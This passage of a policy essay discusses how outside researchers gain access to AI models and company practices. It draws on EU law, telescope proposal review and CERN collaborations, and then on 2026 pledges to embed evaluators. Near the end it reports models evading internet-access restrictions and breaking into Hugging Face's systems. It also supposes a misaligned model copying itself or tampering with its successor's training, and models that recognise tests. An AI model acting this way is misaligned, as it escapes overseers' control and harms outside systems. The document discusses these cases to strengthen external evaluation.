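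Article 40 already applies to AI features within search engines that the Commission designated earlier. Harrington and Vermeulen report that in early 2024 two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, asked Microsoft for data, including data on public use of its Copilot chatbot. By September 2026, AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, harm news sites by taking away their readers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect that researchers will be able to investigate ChatGPT in the same way.

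On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI had until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so in December 2026 researchers could not yet use Article 40 of the Act to demand data about ChatGPT.

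The designation may also cover less than researchers hope. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that it is based on web search, while many people use ChatGPT for conversations that involve no search. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also think the act allows scrutiny of anything that shapes the information ChatGPT presents, from training data to the ranking of sources. The Commission has not settled the point. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a keynote by the social scientist Katrin Weller, calls the search label odd and attributes it to the lack of a category for very large AI platforms.

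Public data will probably be less useful for studying chatbots than for studying social media, because normally only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer. Researchers who want to know what ChatGPT tells teenagers about their health would need records of real conversations. To get them, they would have to go through the coordinator (probably the Irish one for OpenAI, since its EU company is Irish) and meet strict privacy conditions.

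Article 40 is a poor fit for most of the model access that safety researchers want. It entitles people to data about risks from a service that already has users in the EU. ChatGPT's citation records fit that description well, but a request to alter a model's activations or test a checkpoint before release would be hard to justify even under a broad reading of "data".

### The EU code of practice

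A different EU law, the AI Act, covers testing of the models themselves. Harrington and Vermeulen noted in 2024 that it requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them but does not set minimum conditions for outside scrutiny. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap for companies that choose to sign it.

Before release, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Evaluators need relevant expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. A signatory can skip the independent evaluation if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

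After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for judging applications. This improves on rejection "for any reason", because applicants can compare a refusal with a published standard.

Company staff still apply the criteria and decide what number of evaluators is adequate. The code doesn't give rejected evaluators anyone outside the company to appeal to. The Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2026, could ask a signatory to explain its choices. But that oversight covers the company's conduct as a whole and would do little for an evaluator rejected three weeks before a launch.

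### Moving the decision outside the company

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies give legal protection to researchers who test models in good faith. It also proposed that companies either let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts should be safe from suspension, or offer a transparent appeals process. Companies would still set the terms of ordinary access.

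Harrington and Vermeulen went further and recommended an independently mediated programme to give researchers structured access. They addressed this recommendation to policy makers and their other seven to industry, since they thought the more ambitious changes would probably need government action. That seems realistic, because a company has little reason to give up a power that protects it from unwelcome studies.

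Companies have a serious security objection to letting an outside body decide, because they would bear much of the blame if it vetted someone badly. In a compromise based on Article 40, an independent body could judge the merit of proposals, and the company could object to a person or method on specified security grounds. The company would have to offer an alternative, and the body would rule on the objection. This would work less well if the body lacked the expertise to recognise a real security threat, and few academic committees have it.

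Delay is harder to deal with. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, while a coordinator under the Digital Services Act may take 80 working days to decide on a single application. A model could be out of date before the researchers began. An intermediary could avoid much of this delay by approving teams once a year and assigning them to models as they become ready. The Act does not allow for that, because coordinators vet researchers for one project at a time.

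An intermediary also has its own interests. If it depends on AI companies for models or money, it may avoid projects that would annoy them, and academics on its committees may favour their colleagues or their own kind of research. Regulators answer to governments, which can have political reasons to be harsh or lenient with a foreign company. These risks are a reason to require any gatekeeper to publish its criteria and explain its decisions in writing. The company's conflict of interest is more direct, so these risks are a weak argument for leaving the decision with it.

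*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) raises a more basic difficulty. It distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the resources needed to run it, including computing power, data, funding and access to models. The paper applies this distinction to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In some, Africans supplied data or labour for other people's evaluations. In others, they led the design but depended on outsiders to run or continue the work. In a third group, they controlled the design and at least some of the resources, but did not have enough to expand or keep going. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were never more than partially independent.

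This result follows partly from how Adan and colleagues define independence. They count evaluators as independent only if the evaluators can choose what to test without the provider's approval and can continue their work across model releases. That is nearly impossible for anyone whose access the provider can withdraw. The sample is also small, with twelve projects selected because they left enough documentation to study.

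Adan and colleagues analysed three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Most of the ten members come from rich countries, so this pattern isn't limited to poor ones. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any models, but they caution that this doesn't show whether it could have repeated the tests.

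An outside committee that selects projects but relies on the company to open each account would be in much the same position as Social Science One. Adan and colleagues treat resources as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls them for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw them at will. They therefore count philanthropic grants as the evaluator's own, but company credits only partly. For ordinary API access, a company could meet that standard by giving an independent body a year's credits in advance, with no right to take them back. Access to unreleased models would be harder to hand over because the company has to run them itself, so the outside body would need an enforceable contract or a regulator's backing.

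## Selecting projects by peer review

Observatories have to reject good projects, unlike coordinators under the Digital Services Act. An AI company with room for only two visiting researchers would have to do the same. Astronomers have ranked one another's proposals for decades, and some observatories have published enough data to show how well the ranking works.

### From call to decision

Most observatories choose projects in similar steps. Staff publish a call for proposals, and each team responds with a scientific case and a list of the observations it wants. Staff remove proposals that break the rules and send the rest to a time allocation committee of astronomers, most of whom work elsewhere. Members first grade the proposals separately. The committee then drops the lowest-scoring ones without discussion, a step called triage, and discusses and ranks the others. The director makes the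 final decision, usually following the committee's ranking.

The Webb telescope's fifth annual round, Cycle 5, drew 2,930 proposals, then a record for a major observatory, according to Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz's *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (2026). STScI published the call on 1 August 2025 and closed it on 15 October. Reviewers reported 183 possible breaches of the rules, and STScI disqualified 75 proposals. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) lists 26 disqualifications for altered templates, fonts or margins, 22 for exceeding the page limit and 22 for revealing the applicants' identities. Under STScI's *JWST Key Policies* for the next round, staff vote on each suspected breach and the director's office decides. A disqualified team learns which rule it broke and where, but gets no comments on its science.

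About 550 astronomers reviewed the remaining proposals, and the procedure depended on how much telescope time a team requested. Requests for up to 20 hours went to reviewers who graded them individually, without meeting. Most requests for between 20 and 130 hours went to 18 discussion panels, whose members had about two months to submit preliminary grades. The panels then met online for four days, discussed only the top 30 to 35% and graded each proposal again. Two committees met in person to review the largest projects.

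Each panel received hours in proportion to the time that applicants in its field had requested. It ranked enough proposals to fill twice those hours, which left alternatives if two projects turned out to overlap. Panels also considered the balance of subjects.

The reviewers did not know whose proposals they were reading until the ranking was final. They then had about 20 minutes to read statements of expertise from the recommended teams. STScI's *Dual Anonymous Proposals Guide for Reviewers* allows a panel to flag a team that seems unable to do the work, but no lower-ranked project moves up to replace it, so a panel cannot use this check to bring in a favourite that narrowly missed selection.

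The director considered the recommendations on 5 March 2026, and STScI announced the results eight days later, five months after the deadline. Staff still had to check that the telescope could carry out each project as planned.

### The odds in Cycle 5

Of the 2,855 proposals that remained after the disqualifications, 2,568 were general requests for observing time, and most of the others were to analyse archived data. The general requests totalled 99,782 hours. The director accepted 225 of them, for 8,009 hours, which is one in 11.4 proposals and one in 12.5 hours. The ratios differ because the successful teams had asked for slightly less time on average, about 36 hours compared with 39 for all general requests.

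| Size of project | Accepted | Hours awarded | Share of hours | Odds of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small (up to 20 hours) | 105 | 1,116 | 13.9% | 1 in 9.6 |
| Small (over 20, up to 50) | 70 | 2,409 | 30.1% | 1 in 14.2 |
| Medium (over 50, up to 130) | 40 | 3,054 | 38.1% | 1 in 11.3 |
| Large (over 130) | 10 | 1,430 | 17.9% | 1 in 11.1 |

Small projects had the lowest acceptance rate, at about 7%. An average large project uses as much time as 13 very small ones, so ranking projects of all sizes in a single list would force reviewers to compare one ambitious survey with a dozen quick studies. STScI mostly avoids this by sending proposals of different sizes to different reviewers. An AI programme would have similar reasons to judge requests for API credits separately from requests for a place inside the company.

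Of the 240 people who led successful proposals, 111 (46%) had never led a Webb project before. This figure covers only successful proposals, so it doesn't show whether newcomers had as good a chance as experienced leaders.

Reviewers can apply for time themselves. Panelists' proposals succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone. STScI reports that seven of the 28 proposals that went to the panelist's own panel succeeded (25%), compared with 18 of the 215 that went to other panels (8%). If those 28 had had average chances, seven or more would succeed in about one round in 100. The numbers are small, and STScI takes conflicts of interest into account when it assigns reviewers, but the difference deserves attention. Most people who can judge a study of an AI model's internals would probably like to run one too, so the same conflict could arise.

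The low success rate also means that most rejected projects were worth doing. De Becker estimates that 80 to 90% of telescope proposals are good or very good, a few percent are weak and a few percent are excellent. Some reviewers therefore look for a reason to reject a proposal instead of a reason to support it.

### Time outside the competition

Scientists who build an instrument for a telescope usually receive guaranteed observing time in return for years of work. This encourages people to take on work that produces few publications while it lasts, but it also lets them claim some of the best targets before anyone else can apply. On the Webb telescope, other astronomers need a scientific reason to repeat guaranteed observations.

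In AI, the company's own employees build the model, and they already have access. The nearest equivalent among outsiders would be a group that builds something other researchers need, such as a shared set of test environments or an interface for studying activations safely. Guaranteed access would be a reasonable reward for that work.

The agencies that paid for Webb are also guaranteed minimum shares of its observing time. Over the telescope's lifetime, at least 15% must go to scientists in the European Space Agency's member states and at least 5% to scientists in Canada. STScI has not had to reserve this time, because the ordinary competition has met both minimums. In Cycle 5 the shares were 26.5% and 5.6%.

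Director's discretionary time on the James Webb Space Telescope is for projects that cannot wait for the annual round or that nobody has proposed. According to STScI's *JWST Opportunities and Policies*, astronomers can apply for it at any time. An AI programme needs something similar, because a committee that only ranks the proposals it receives may get 40 on deception and none on a neglected risk. But if the company controls the discretionary share of access, it can use it to bypass the committee, so the programme should cap that share and publish the reasons for each award.

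Astronomers can also use a target of opportunity proposal to ask in advance for permission to observe an event they cannot schedule. Cycle 5 reviewers considered 94 of these proposals and recommended seven, including plans to observe an asteroid that threatens Earth and an impact on Jupiter or Saturn.

The same method would suit tests of AI models before release, for which a five-month review is too slow. A committee could approve a test months in advance, to begin only once a company has a near-final model with certain abilities. The researchers would prepare in the meantime.

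### Hiding names at Hubble

Until 2018, reviewers of Hubble Space Telescope proposals could see who had written them. *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (Reid, 2014) covers 9,410 proposals from ten rounds between 2001 and 2012. Proposals led by men succeeded 23.5% of the time, and those led by women 18.1%. Chance could explain the gap in any one round, but men had a higher success rate in all ten.

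Reid, who worked at STScI, examined where the gap arose. In the last two of these rounds, reviewers' individual grades eliminated 37.3% of men's proposals and 38.8% of women's. Of the proposals that went on to discussion, panels accepted about 34% of men's and 29% of women's. Most of the gap therefore arose during the discussion stage. Panels with more women did not produce more equal results.

Success rates also varied with age. Women who had earned their doctorates since 2000 did slightly better than men of the same generation, at 22.9% against 20%. Among older astronomers, women succeeded 11.8% of the time and men 21.9%. Reid thought something other than scientific merit was probably influencing the panels, but could not identify it from the data.

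STScI then hid the applicants' identities in stages. It took the leader's name off the front page, replaced first names with initials, and listed the team alphabetically so that reviewers could not easily tell who was in charge. In 2018 it adopted dual-anonymous review, in which applicants and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Applicants had to write about their own earlier work as if someone else had done it. A neutral observer sat in on the panels and intervened if the discussion turned to the team.

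*Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) analysed 15,545 applications from 16 rounds. Men had a success rate of 23% and women 19% over the whole period, compared with 23.5% and 18.6% in the 11 rounds before the changes. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between rounds, Johnson and Kirk estimated that the gap was about five percentage points before the changes and two afterwards. Women's success rate rose by about two points while men's hardly moved, which would imply rates of roughly 23% for men and 21% for women afterwards.

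They also compared 25,069 individual ratings from one round before the changes and three after. In the earlier round, male reviewers rated women's proposals slightly lower than men's, by 0.09 of a standard deviation, but they showed no such difference in the later rounds.

A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that anonymity caused the improvement. STScI changed the process for everyone at once, so no applicants remained under the old rules for comparison. The gap might have narrowed anyway, because the proportion of women among applicants was growing, especially among younger astronomers, for whom the gap was already small. In the last round before the changes, after the director had warned panels about unconscious bias, the gap was only 1.7 points.

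The timing also raises doubt, because only the last of Johnson and Kirk's five "after" rounds was fully anonymous. In Berkowitz (2021), *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*, Reid recalls that early measures such as removing the leader's name changed nothing, yet the model's estimated improvement covers all five rounds together. Both main results were also only just statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce effects this large nearly one time in 20.

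Berkowitz reports that the gap later shrank to about one point over the first three fully anonymous rounds. The share of successful proposals from people who had never led one before rose to 30%, from around 5% in the previous decade. A slow change in the profession is unlikely to explain so large a jump.

Part of it may reflect a change in who led the teams. Once a famous name no longer helped, a group had less reason to put its most senior member in charge, and junior astronomers had told STScI that anonymity would encourage them to lead. *JWST Cycle 4* (Watkins, 2024) reports an even higher average of 48% for Webb, but that is weaker evidence because hardly anyone had led a project on such a new telescope.

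NASA saw a similar result in a programme that funds astrophysics data analysis. Before it introduced anonymity, women submitted 26% of the proposals and received 16% of the top rankings. Afterwards, the figures were 31% and 32%. Anonymity seems to help newcomers and probably helps women, but these figures don't measure whether the selected projects produced better science.

### Applicants as reviewers at ALMA

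The problem at ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, was reviewers' workload. By 2019 it needed 158 reviewers on 25 panels, and panelists typically had to read around 100 proposals each. In 2021 ALMA moved most proposals to distributed peer review, in which each applicant team must assess some of the other proposals.

Every team that submits a proposal to the ALMA telescope names one member to rank ten proposals from best to worst and comment on each. If that person doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. The reviewers never meet. They can read one another's anonymous comments and revise their rankings, but they have changed only 6.5% of them. About 1,100 people, including students, now review proposals each year.

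*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared the two systems using more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews from 2011 to 2025. The overall patterns were much the same. Under both, proposals from North America and Europe ranked above average and those from first-time leaders ranked low. The top 15% of proposals covered about 87% of the proposed subjects, whether or not a panel met to discuss them.

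Individual reviewers disagreed widely. About 26% of the proposals under distributed review were ranked first by one reviewer and last by another. Two reviewers who had read the same pair of proposals put them in the same order 56 or 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Panel members had agreed no more often before they met, so distributed review did not cause the disagreement.

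Discussion raised agreement to between 63 and 71%. Some of that increase may have come from reviewers correcting mistakes, and some from reviewers deferring to a confident colleague. Even when a panel agrees, another panel might choose differently. Reid cites the few cases in which separate panels ranked the same proposals. Their final selections matched by only 50 to 60%.

Averaging reviewers' ranks reduces the effect of their disagreements. On a scale of one to ten, individual ranks for a typical ALMA proposal varied by about 2.6 places around their mean. The uncertainty in the average is about 0.8 of a place with ten reviewers (2.6/√10) and 1.5 places with three. Ten reviewers can therefore separate strong proposals from weak ones, but they can't order the many good ones near the cut-off. An AI programme that asked three experts to rank 30 good proposals would be choosing partly at random.

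The written comments were mostly useful. In 2025, Carpenter and Corvillón asked volunteers to judge other reviewers' comments without seeing the accompanying ranks. The 228 volunteers rated 54% as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality, and students' comments were as good as those of senior astronomers. But each team receives ten sets of comments, so the chance of getting at least one low-quality set is about 65%. A panel chair used to catch such comments, but nobody can easily check all 16,000 sets a year.

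The study cannot separate the effects of distributed review from those of anonymity, because ALMA introduced both in 2021. ALMA also changed who reviewed proposals and, later, how it matched reviewers to them. Any of these changes might explain a difference between the two periods. Where the results were similar, two effects could have cancelled each other out.

The most experienced leaders lost much of their advantage, and the decline began in 2019, when ALMA still used panels but had stopped showing which team member was the leader. Carpenter and Corvillón therefore think anonymity is the more likely cause. To settle the question, an observatory would have to randomly assign similar proposals to either anonymous panels or anonymous distributed review.

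### Ranking AI projects before checking the team

Webb's order of review would suit many applications for access to AI models. Reviewers would rank the studies without knowing who had proposed them. Someone else would then check whether the highest-ranked teams were genuine, competent and safe to trust with the model.

STScI already applies a legal restriction on nationality in this way. US law bars NASA from bilateral activity with China. Cowing (2026) reports in *JWST Cycle 6 Call for Proposals Policy Update [China]* that the committee still reviews proposals from teams based entirely in China, or in China and the United States, and that these teams can win telescope time but not funding.

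For AI, the main benefit of hiding applicants' names from the company until independent reviewers have ranked the proposals would be to protect critics. A company that sees names from the start can reject someone who embarrassed it last year and blame the quality of the proposal. If it learns the names only after reviewers have ranked that person's proposal third out of 100, it has to overrule them to block the project, and it should have to give a reason. Ranking proposals before vetting applicants would also save work. At the Webb telescope's success rate, a security team would investigate about 250 applicant teams instead of nearly 3,000.

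The security check would need to be much more thorough than Webb's review of expertise. STScI gives panels about 20 minutes to read all the statements of expertise, and tells them to look only for extreme cases. A panel couldn't establish in that time whether a laboratory can prevent the theft of a model that has no safeguards. The check also requires people with different skills, who should not be the ones who ranked the proposals.

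Keeping the two groups apart would let a company improve on Webb's rule for disqualified teams. Webb does not reassign their hours, which matters little when it has 8,000 hours to allocate. A company with three places would waste a third of its programme if it disqualified one team and left the place empty. It could instead offer the place to the next team on the list, as long as the security staff did not know which team that was.

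Some projects pose dangers no matter who proposes them. A plan to remove a model's safeguards and ask it about pathogens, for example, needs a safety review, which specialists can do from the anonymized proposal.

Anonymity will often be incomplete, because only a few groups may use a particular method to study a model's internals, and an expert will guess which one is applying. Astronomers have the same difficulty, but Berkowitz reports that NASA reviewers felt freer to concentrate on the science even when they could guess the applicant's name. In a trial that began in 2020, Australian organisations extended anonymous review to supercomputers and particle accelerators. Applicants could describe their experience and equipment as long as they did not identify themselves. Applicants for model access could describe their computing resources and security arrangements in the same way.

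Reviewers can still see the subject of an anonymous proposal. An employee who reads a proposal to test whether the company's monitoring works will recognise an unwelcome study. Anonymous review therefore does not remove the need for reviewers from outside the company.

Anonymous review also works less well for embedded evaluators. A company that admits someone for three months needs to know whether that person has good judgement, is discreet and can work with staff, and a panel can't assess this from an anonymous plan. The panel could rank the questions to investigate, and a second process that isn't anonymous could choose the people.

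### Showing plans to rivals

In distributed review, ten people see each proposal, and most of them are competing for the same telescope time. Astronomers accept this partly because a stolen idea is hard to use. Whoever takes it still needs telescope time, and may have to wait a year for the next competition.

A researcher who reviews a clever plan for testing a public model could run the experiment the same week. Proposals may also contain dangerous material, such as a new method of getting past a model's safeguards, or mention an unreleased model that would interest a reviewer at another company. STScI keeps the scientific case confidential even after it accepts a proposal. That would be a sensible minimum for AI, but confidentiality is harder to maintain with 1,100 reviewers than with a panel of eight.

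Reviewers might also mark down their competitors. At ALMA they would gain almost nothing, since each ranks only ten of about 1,600 proposals. In an AI programme with 20 applicants, ten proposals would be half the total, and a dishonest reviewer could noticeably improve their own chances.

The best review method therefore depends on the access being offered. A $1,000 grant of API credits doesn't justify ten expert reviews, and a basic eligibility check would be enough. Distributed review could work for large grants of computing time on public models, where there are many applicants and few secrets. For unreleased models, it would be safer to use a small panel whose members have signed confidentiality agreements and have no application in the round. Applicants could put their most sensitive methods in an appendix that only the panel reads.

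### More proposals, and AI on both sides

Webb's committee is already struggling with the number of proposals. Astronomers submitted 3,639 for Cycle 6, 24% more than for Cycle 5. STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* explains that most small projects will now go to reviewers who do not meet. People who led a Cycle 6 proposal may also have to review in Cycle 7, or find a teammate who will. STScI is moving towards ALMA's system, but it does not yet make a team's own proposal conditional on the team doing its reviews.

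AI tools make proposals easier to write, so applicants may be tempted to submit more. If every proposal had an independent 9% chance, someone who submitted ten would have a 61% chance of at least one success. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz warn applicants that the process is not a lottery. They offer anecdotal evidence that the people who submitted the most proposals in Cycle 5 had none accepted. Even if the strategy fails, it takes up reviewers' time.

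After noticing that some researchers were submitting large numbers of applications, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each project leader to six a year, according to UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications*. AERA's *NIH Issues Policy on Supporting Fairness and Originality in Research Applications* reports that, since September 2025, the agency has also not considered an application original if AI has significantly developed it.

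STScI lets applicants use AI but requires them to state the program, its version and what they used it for. Under its Cycle 6 rules, it disqualifies teams that fail to disclose this or that cite papers an AI has invented. In Cycle 5 it issued five warnings over AI and disqualified nobody, probably because undisclosed use is hard to detect. For access to AI models, a cap on applications looks more practical than a ban on AI writing, because staff can count applications more reliably than they can tell who wrote them. The cap should apply to teams as well as leaders, or a group could get around it by naming a different leader.

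AI might also help with the reviewing. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a language model act as reviewers and another combines their verdicts. The system classified Hubble proposals as accepted or rejected with 87% accuracy. But observatories do not publish rejected proposals, so Wang and colleagues made substitutes by deleting sentences from the abstracts of accepted ones, shuffling the rest and replacing precise figures with vague words.

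Recognising a damaged abstract is much easier than choosing between two good proposals, which is what a committee spends most of its time on. The system also used an open model from 2024, so the test could not show whether current models, which are far more capable, are much better reviewers, as they may be. An observatory could run a better test by giving a model the full text of old proposals, including rejected ones, and comparing its rankings with those of several independent panels. Since human reviewers agree so little, the model would have to match the average of many reviewers rather than a single reviewer's verdict.

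STScI forbids reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools, because this breaks confidentiality. The rule matters even more when the proposal is about an AI company. A reviewer who pastes a plan for testing one company's model into another company's chatbot has sent it to a competitor. If the chatbot belongs to the company under study, the reviewer may have revealed a surprise test to it. A programme that wants AI help should run a model with public weights on its own computers, and could begin with simple checks for page limits, names and invented references.

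## Giving outsiders the access of insiders

Some research takes years and depends on knowledge that only an organisation's insiders have, so competitions for hours or credits can't support it. A physicist who studies collisions at CERN has to know which parts of the detector were faulty on a given day and how the software corrected for them. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments on the Large Hadron Collider, therefore admit the people who want the data as members. ATLAS has around 180 institutions and nearly 3,000 scientific authors, and CMS is of similar size.

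### Joining an experiment

A university group that wants to join ATLAS first discusses with the experiment's leaders what work it could take on. It then submits an expression of interest describing its people, funding and proposed work, and the collaboration board, which represents the member institutions, votes on it. The board mainly considers whether the newcomers will be useful and will stay. It doesn't rank their scientific ideas against those of other applicants, as a telescope committee would. A group too small to manage alone can join through a member institution.

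Members pay for the experiment as well as working on it. Their funding agencies sign a memorandum with CERN stating what each will contribute. Institutions share the common running costs according to how many scientists with doctorates they have on the experiment, at very roughly 10,000 Swiss francs per scientist per year. Students aren't counted. Detector upgrades cost extra, and institutions often contribute by building components themselves.

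Each institution must also contribute work, roughly in proportion to its number of authors. Its members take shifts in the control room, calibrate instruments, maintain software and check data quality. Every analysis relies on this work, though little of it leads directly to a discovery.

Individuals have to earn authorship separately. A newcomer to ATLAS agrees on a technical project with a supervisor, spends at least 80 working days on it over about a year, and devotes at least half of their research time to the experiment. After that, ATLAS papers list them alphabetically with everyone else, normally until a year after they leave. CMS also expects months of service work from new authors. ATLAS has a shorter route for outside specialists, such as theorists or machine learning researchers, who can become associates for a limited time to work with members on one project.

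### From internal note to published result

Members of the collaboration can use all the recorded data, read one another's internal notes and attend working meetings, whichever institution employs them. In return, they may not show any of this material to outsiders until the collaboration approves it.

A small team usually carries out each analysis. It develops its method on simulated collisions and often leaves the most interesting part of the real data unexamined, so that nobody can adjust the method, even unconsciously, to produce a discovery. The team writes an internal note and presents it to the working group for that subject. A review panel of members who did not do the analysis then questions the team, sometimes for months. ATLAS calls this panel an editorial board, and CMS calls it an analysis review committee. Once the panel is satisfied, the team sends the draft paper to the whole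 collaboration, and any member can comment. The team has to answer the comments before the leadership signs off and sends the paper to a journal, where outside referees review it.

The process helps keep mistaken claims from being published. In April 2011, someone posted on a blog the abstract of an internal note that ATLAS had not reviewed. A few members believed they had seen signs of the Higgs boson, a long-sought particle, at a mass of about 115 GeV (a unit physicists use for particle masses). In May, ATLAS released a checked analysis of more data, which showed no such signal. When ATLAS and CMS announced the Higgs boson in July 2012, they put its mass at about 125 GeV.

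The collaboration therefore publishes as a single body, which has drawbacks. Outside physicists cannot check an analysis against the data until the experiment releases them, which takes years. CMS first released research-quality data in 2014, from collisions recorded in 2010, and ATLAS did not do so until 2024. A member who disagrees with a result can object during the review or take their name off the paper, but cannot publish a rival analysis of unreleased data. Readers also can't tell who did what. The 2015 paper in which ATLAS and CMS jointly measured the Higgs boson's mass had more than 5,000 authors.

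Having two experiments partly makes up for the lack of outside checking. ATLAS and CMS compete, and each normally keeps its unfinished results from the other, so agreement between them is evidence that a result is real. It isn't proof, because internal review is good at catching mistakes but can't rule out chance. In December 2015 both reported a slight excess of photon pairs at around 750 GeV, and by August 2016 further data had shown that it was a fluke.

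### The pledges of September 2026

AI companies had hosted embedded evaluators only twice before September 2026. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March, and some months later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. There they investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The evaluators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

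In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He presented this as a unilateral commitment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their companies to much less than a contract with a named evaluator would.

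"Employee-like" access is a vague standard because employees, from receptionists to the head of research, have different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues suggest a more useful standard, the access given to staff who carry out similar risk assessments or to senior alignment researchers. Evaluators would also get any other information they requested unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. Restricting access would then require justification, much as it does at ATLAS, where members can see everything by default.

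In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies also pledged to the US government that they would partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker than Altman's, because a company could arguably keep it by giving a partner an API key. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI later presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the assessments plausibly meet the Accord's terms but fall short of what Altman promised.

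### The case for working inside

Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for three days shortly before its release, and has since argued that such tests come too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in as the main example. The break-in happened much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so no test of that checkpoint could have caught it. Companies use new models internally long before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that time. It might, for example, set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training.

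Apollo's second point, which Charnock and colleagues also make, is that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, a risk may depend on whether the monitoring system covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo's third point concerns models that recognise when they are being tested.

Not all of these problems require embedding an evaluator in the company. If the only problem were timing, a company could give outsiders remote access to earlier checkpoints, as OpenAI did for the study of reward-seeking in o3. Embedding is much harder to replace when the question concerns procedures, because an evaluator has to talk to the people who follow them and look at the systems they use. It may also help with models that recognise tests, because an embedded evaluator can examine records of ordinary internal work, in which a model has fewer cues that it is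 being tested.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that working on site can be more secure, because a company can control sensitive material better on its own machines and premises than when it sends the material elsewhere. Evaluators on site can follow up a surprising result immediately, and those who already know the company's systems can start work sooner after an incident.

Visitors will also come across secrets that have nothing to do with their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them physically away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before they join a competitor. Each measure makes some sense, but a visitor who is closely supervised and can enter only one room has much less freedom than an employee.

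Other industries have accepted this kind of intrusion. American law provides for inspectors at nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites around the world. Those inspectors can usually rely on legal powers, but an embedded evaluator at an AI company relies on an agreement with the company, so the terms of that agreement matter more.

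Evidence that embedding works in AI is still limited. METR's March visit to Anthropic was productive, but it was a single case, and METR examined only part of the monitoring system. Nobody has compared what an embedded team finds with what an equally skilled outside team would find in the same time.

### Five conditions

Six days after the pledges, an association of evaluation organisations published an open letter on what they should mean in practice. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for five things:

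1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep control of what they write, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time and for narrow reasons.
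4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure enough to survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant staff. Customers' sensitive data are an exception.

Some of the signatories work for organisations that hope to carry out the evaluations, including Transluce and METR, so they have an interest in generous terms. They also know from experience what obstructs the work. The fifth condition is the most demanding and closely matches the definition that Charnock and colleagues use. The second condition resembles CERN's reliance on two experiments, except that the evaluators would be free to disagree publicly during their work.

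The signatories did not present embedding as a replacement for broader access. Even a generous programme would admit only a few organisations, so academics elsewhere would still need models and data they could study for themselves.

### What Anthropic has set up

On 18 September, the day of the letter, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work of testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would consider pooled or government funding better.

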